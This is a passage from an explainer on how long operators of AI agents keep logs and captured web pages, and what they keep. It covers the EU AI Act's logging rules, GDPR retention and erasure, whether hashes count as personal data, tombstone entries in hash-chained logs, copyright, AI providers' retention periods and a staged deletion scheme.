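Sharif recommends keeping Agent Audit Trail records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. The draft attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and gives an outdated starting date, so operators should rely on the Act itself for the legal requirements.

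### Whether the logs must include page content

Article 12 doesn't mention web pages. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. The lack of a similar rule for other systems suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require a copy of every input, so a hash-only log may be enough for many uses. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, note that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. They propose keeping a complete one, including the results of each tool call. Both work for JFrog, whose software could store such records.

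The argument for keeping content relies on the purposes in Article 12. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects a candidate after confusing her with someone of the same name on a web page. If the page later changes, its address and a hash may not be enough to discover the mistake. A regulator could reasonably argue that the log did not record an event relevant to identifying a risk.

Some researchers favour more detailed logs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a compliance checklist for developers that covers how detailed their logs are and whether they record what external AI components returned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on logs complete enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. That standard goes further than the wording of Article 12, which requires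 a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

Technical standards may narrow the disagreement. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, covers which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect privacy. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June 2026 that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final.

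Even when six months is enough to comply with the Act, it may be too short for an operator that has to defend itself. The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office five years to penalise infringements by the operators it supervises. The AI Office can order them to retain data, but this can't recover pages they have already deleted. An operator that deleted everything after six months could face an accusation four years later with no evidence of what its agent read.

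Other laws may require an explanation, which a hash cannot provide. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) argues that under US credit law, if an agent influences a lending decision, its records must let the lender reconstruct the main reasons for that decision. If the agent read online that an applicant's employer was closing, the lender would need that reason in words.

### Personal data in saved pages

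The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how long operators can keep personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. The limit also covers published information. In the 2014 Google Spain case, the EU's highest court held that a search engine processes personal data when it indexes published pages containing people's names. An operator who archives a news article about an engineer at a water utility is therefore almost certainly processing the engineer's personal data.

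Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the operator may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, and the UK's privacy regulator, which applies a nearly identical rule, expects organisations to set their own periods and justify them. An operator could justify keeping records for a year by showing that clients have that long to dispute a report, but would find it much harder to justify keeping them because the pages might be useful someday.

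Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the operator no longer needs it. Operators normally have one month to respond. They may refuse if they need the data to comply with a legal obligation, to bring or defend a legal claim, or to exercise freedom of expression. If the engineer is already suing over the report, the operator has a strong case for keeping the article. The law is less clear about an operator who keeps thousands of pages in case someone complains.

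AWS advises removing personal details before a log reaches storage. If the software hashes the original web page but stores only the redacted version, the stored copy won't match the hash. The operator can fix this by logging a hash of each version, but the hash of the original then needs a secret salt. Otherwise, someone with the redacted copy could recover a removed name by guessing.

AWS also recommends storing compliance logs in a mode that prevents anyone from altering or deleting them before a set date. This stops an operator from tampering with the evidence, but it also stops them from erasing a name the redaction software missed. Encrypting each record before storing it would help, because the operator could then destroy the key to make the record unreadable, even though the locked file would remain.

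### Whether a hash is personal data

The hash of the water page is not personal data, because the page is not about a person. The hash of a patient's test results is harder to classify. In 2014, the EU's national privacy regulators classified hashing as pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with a code that someone can link back to the person using other information. They were concerned partly because someone can recover predictable data from its hash by guessing, as in the earlier clinic example. European guidance therefore does not treat hashing alone as a reliable way to make data anonymous.

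Under EU case law, whether data is personal can depend on who holds it and whether they could identify the person. *Breyer* (2016) concerned the IP addresses of visitors to German government websites. The EU's highest court held that these could be personal data for the website's operator if it had legal means, which it was reasonably likely to use, of identifying visitors with help from their internet provider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had sent an accounting firm comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of their names. The court held that such data could be personal for the agency, which could link the codes to names, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so.

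Neither case concerned hashes of web pages, so applying them to an agent's log requires some interpretation. If an operator knows that a hash came from a particular patient's page and can test the possible results against the hash, it is very probably personal data for that operator. A time-stamping authority that receives only one hash covering 200 entries has almost no way to identify anyone, so the hash is probably not personal data for the authority.

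The rest of a log entry can be personal data whether or not the hash is. An entry showing that Maria's agent opened a page about HIV treatment at 9:14 reveals something about Maria. Some web addresses also contain a person's name or account number. The GDPR may therefore apply even to a log that contains no page text.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a definition of personal data that depends more explicitly on who holds the data. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these amendments are still under negotiation, unlike the changes to the AI Act. Freshfields, another law firm, expects agreement on them in the first half of 2027.

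### Erasing an entry from a chained log

Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next entry. Sharif's draft solves this with a tombstone, a replacement entry that keeps the original's number, time and link to the previous entry. The tombstone also records the reason for the deletion and the original entry's hash. A program verifying the chain can compare this hash with the one in the next entry and accept the gap if the two match.

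In the draft, a tombstone keeps the stored hash and the original signature, and someone can use either to test guesses about the deleted fields. The draft's claim that a tombstone removes all personal data from the record is therefore too strong. A secret salt in each entry would prevent such guessing if the operator destroyed the salt when erasing the entry.

An operator could also use tombstones to hide embarrassing evidence. If its agent misread the water page, the operator could delete the entry and cite a privacy request. A checker would see that an entry had existed, but not what it contained. An outside auditor could check that each deletion corresponded to a real request.

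*Agent Flight Recorder* makes entries unreadable by destroying encryption keys. The software calculates each entry's key from a master key that covers a longer period, so it can recalculate an entry's key after that key is deleted. The operator therefore has to destroy or replace the master key, taking care not to lose access to other entries from the same period. The paper doesn't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. It says compliance depends on the country, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still point to a person.

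Operators who timestamp entries on a public blockchain should publish only a combined hash of many entries, because nobody can realistically delete what is published there. In draft guidance from 2025, the EU's privacy regulators advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection rules.

### Copyright and contract terms

Saving a web page copies it, and copyright normally lets the owner control copying. EU law has an exception for temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process, and in 2014 the EU's highest court applied it to the copies a browser makes when someone views a page. An archive that lasts a year is not temporary in this sense, so the operator needs another exception or the owner's permission.

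Research organisations have the clearest exception. A 2019 EU directive lets them keep copies of works they analyse with software for scientific research, so that they can verify their results. Other organisations may also copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. It is debatable whether checking a citation six months later is still part of that analysis.

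Keeping a short passage is easier to justify under copyright law than keeping a whole page. Copyright does not protect facts, so anyone may record that a lead level was 4 micrograms per litre. EU law permits quotations for purposes such as criticism or review, within limits, but a passage in a private log may not qualify because the operator isn't using it to comment on anything. A hash contains none of the page's wording, so keeping one is very unlikely to infringe copyright.

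In the United States, whether an operator may keep full copies of web pages depends on fair use, which courts assess case by case. In 2006, a federal court found that Google's stored copies of web pages, which it kept for only about two to three weeks, were fair use. In 2024, an appeals court rejected the Internet Archive's fair use defence for lending complete scans of books. A private archive read only in a dispute competes much less with the original, which should help the operator. But no court seems to have ruled on archives of the pages that AI agents read.

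Contracts can be stricter than copyright law. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini service let customers store the text of search-based answers for 30 days to evaluate how it was displayed, or for six months in a user's chat history. Neither purpose covers an audit archive. A deployer of a high-risk system could probably comply with both the terms and the AI Act by logging the time of each search and a hash of the answer without its text, but a citation checker would then have very little to examine.

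### What AI providers keep

A customer who keeps no records may hope that the AI provider has them. Providers' published policies in 2025 gave these standard periods for developers using their models, which may have changed since:

| Service | Standard period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Longer if the law requires it |
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Up to two years for content that breaks its usage rules |
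| Google Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring | 30 days for data from answers that use Google Search |

Providers keep these logs mainly to detect misuse, and customers generally can't search them for an old page. OpenAI also stored responses from one of its main developer interfaces for 30 days by default, during which the customer could retrieve them. Under agreements with some business customers, providers keep almost nothing after returning an answer.

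If someone questions the lead level two months after the agent's run, the provider will probably have deleted its copy. If the customer kept nothing either, the checker has only the report and the live page. Even if the provider still had the log, it would contain only what passed through the provider's systems, which might not include a page the customer's own software had fetched and filtered.

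A court can extend a provider's retention period, but this rarely helps customers. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not give customers access to the logs, and the obligation to preserve new ones ended that September.

### Deleting a record in stages

An operator doesn't have to delete a whole record at once. It can keep the full page while most questions arrive, then reduce it to the cited passages, and later to hashes. The periods below are only an example:

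| Time since publication | What the operator keeps | What the checker loses at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | Full capture, delivered text and hashes | Nothing |
| 90 days to 2 years | Cited passages with their headings, and all hashes | Layout, images, uncited text and proof of everything the model received |
| 2 to 6 years | Addresses, times and hashes | The wording of the cited passages |

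In the running example, the full copies are enough to explain all 145 failed citations. After the first deletion, the stored passages alone are enough to explain about 130, because the other 15 errors depend on text elsewhere on the page.

After the second deletion, the checker depends on hash matches. With paragraph hashes, it could explain about 95 of the failures in the earlier example, but probably fewer after two years, because more of the cited passages will have changed. By then, the hashes are mainly useful for authenticating copies that other people kept.

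The software has to calculate all the hashes when the agent reads the page and record them in a timestamped log. If the operator hashes a passage only on the day it deletes the full page, the hash can't show that nobody edited the passage during the previous 90 days. The page text should also be in a separate store, linked to the log by entry number, as Sharif's draft requires for any raw data an operator keeps. The operator can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

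Checking every citation automatically before deleting the full copies is also sensible, because the software can find mistakes while all the evidence is available and the operator can correct the report. But the result of the check is a poor substitute for the page, since nobody can test whether the checker was right once the copies are gone.

Auditors need full copies for longer, but only of some pages. An operator could keep the pages behind a random sample of 400 citations for two years. If the agent misreported 10% of the sampled citations, its true error rate would be roughly between 7% and 13%, with 95% confidence. An auditor could use the sample to estimate how reliable the agent was, but it would probably not include any particular disputed citation.

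Scheduled deletion must stop when a dispute begins. In the United States, parties have a duty to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the property developer complains on day 85, the operator should exempt the water page from the deletion scheduled for day 90. Deleting the page under an existing schedule before anyone complains is much easier to defend than deleting it afterwards.

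### The case for keeping only hashes

Some operators may prefer to skip the first two stages and store only hashes from the beginning. They then hold less personal data and copied material, so a breach does less harm. If an agent uses its owner's login to read bank and medical pages, a stolen archive of full captures could reveal balances, diagnoses and perhaps access codes. A stolen hash-only log would reveal which sites the agent visited and when, which can still be sensitive, but the thief would have to guess the content.

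But a log can contain too little to serve its purpose. If the water page has changed and nobody else has a copy, a hash usually can't show whether the page gave a 4 or a 7. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty, but can't show that effective human oversight was possible if it lacks the information needed to judge the decision. An operator could also use privacy as an excuse for keeping records too sparse to expose its agent's mistakes.

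Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is processed for, so how much an operator may keep depends on that purpose. If the operator's legitimate purpose is to settle disputes about what a page contained, a hash alone will often be inadequate. The operator still has to show that it can't achieve this purpose with less than the text it keeps, which is easier for a cited passage than for a complete page.

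Privacy is a weak reason to keep only a hash of the city's water page, which is public and contains little or no personal data. The operator would lose useful evidence and gain almost no privacy, though copyright may still be a reason to keep a passage instead of the whole page. Privacy is a much stronger reason when the page is a patient's account at a clinic. In that case, the operator could encrypt the cited passage and give the only key to the patient, who could reveal the text if they wanted to dispute the report.
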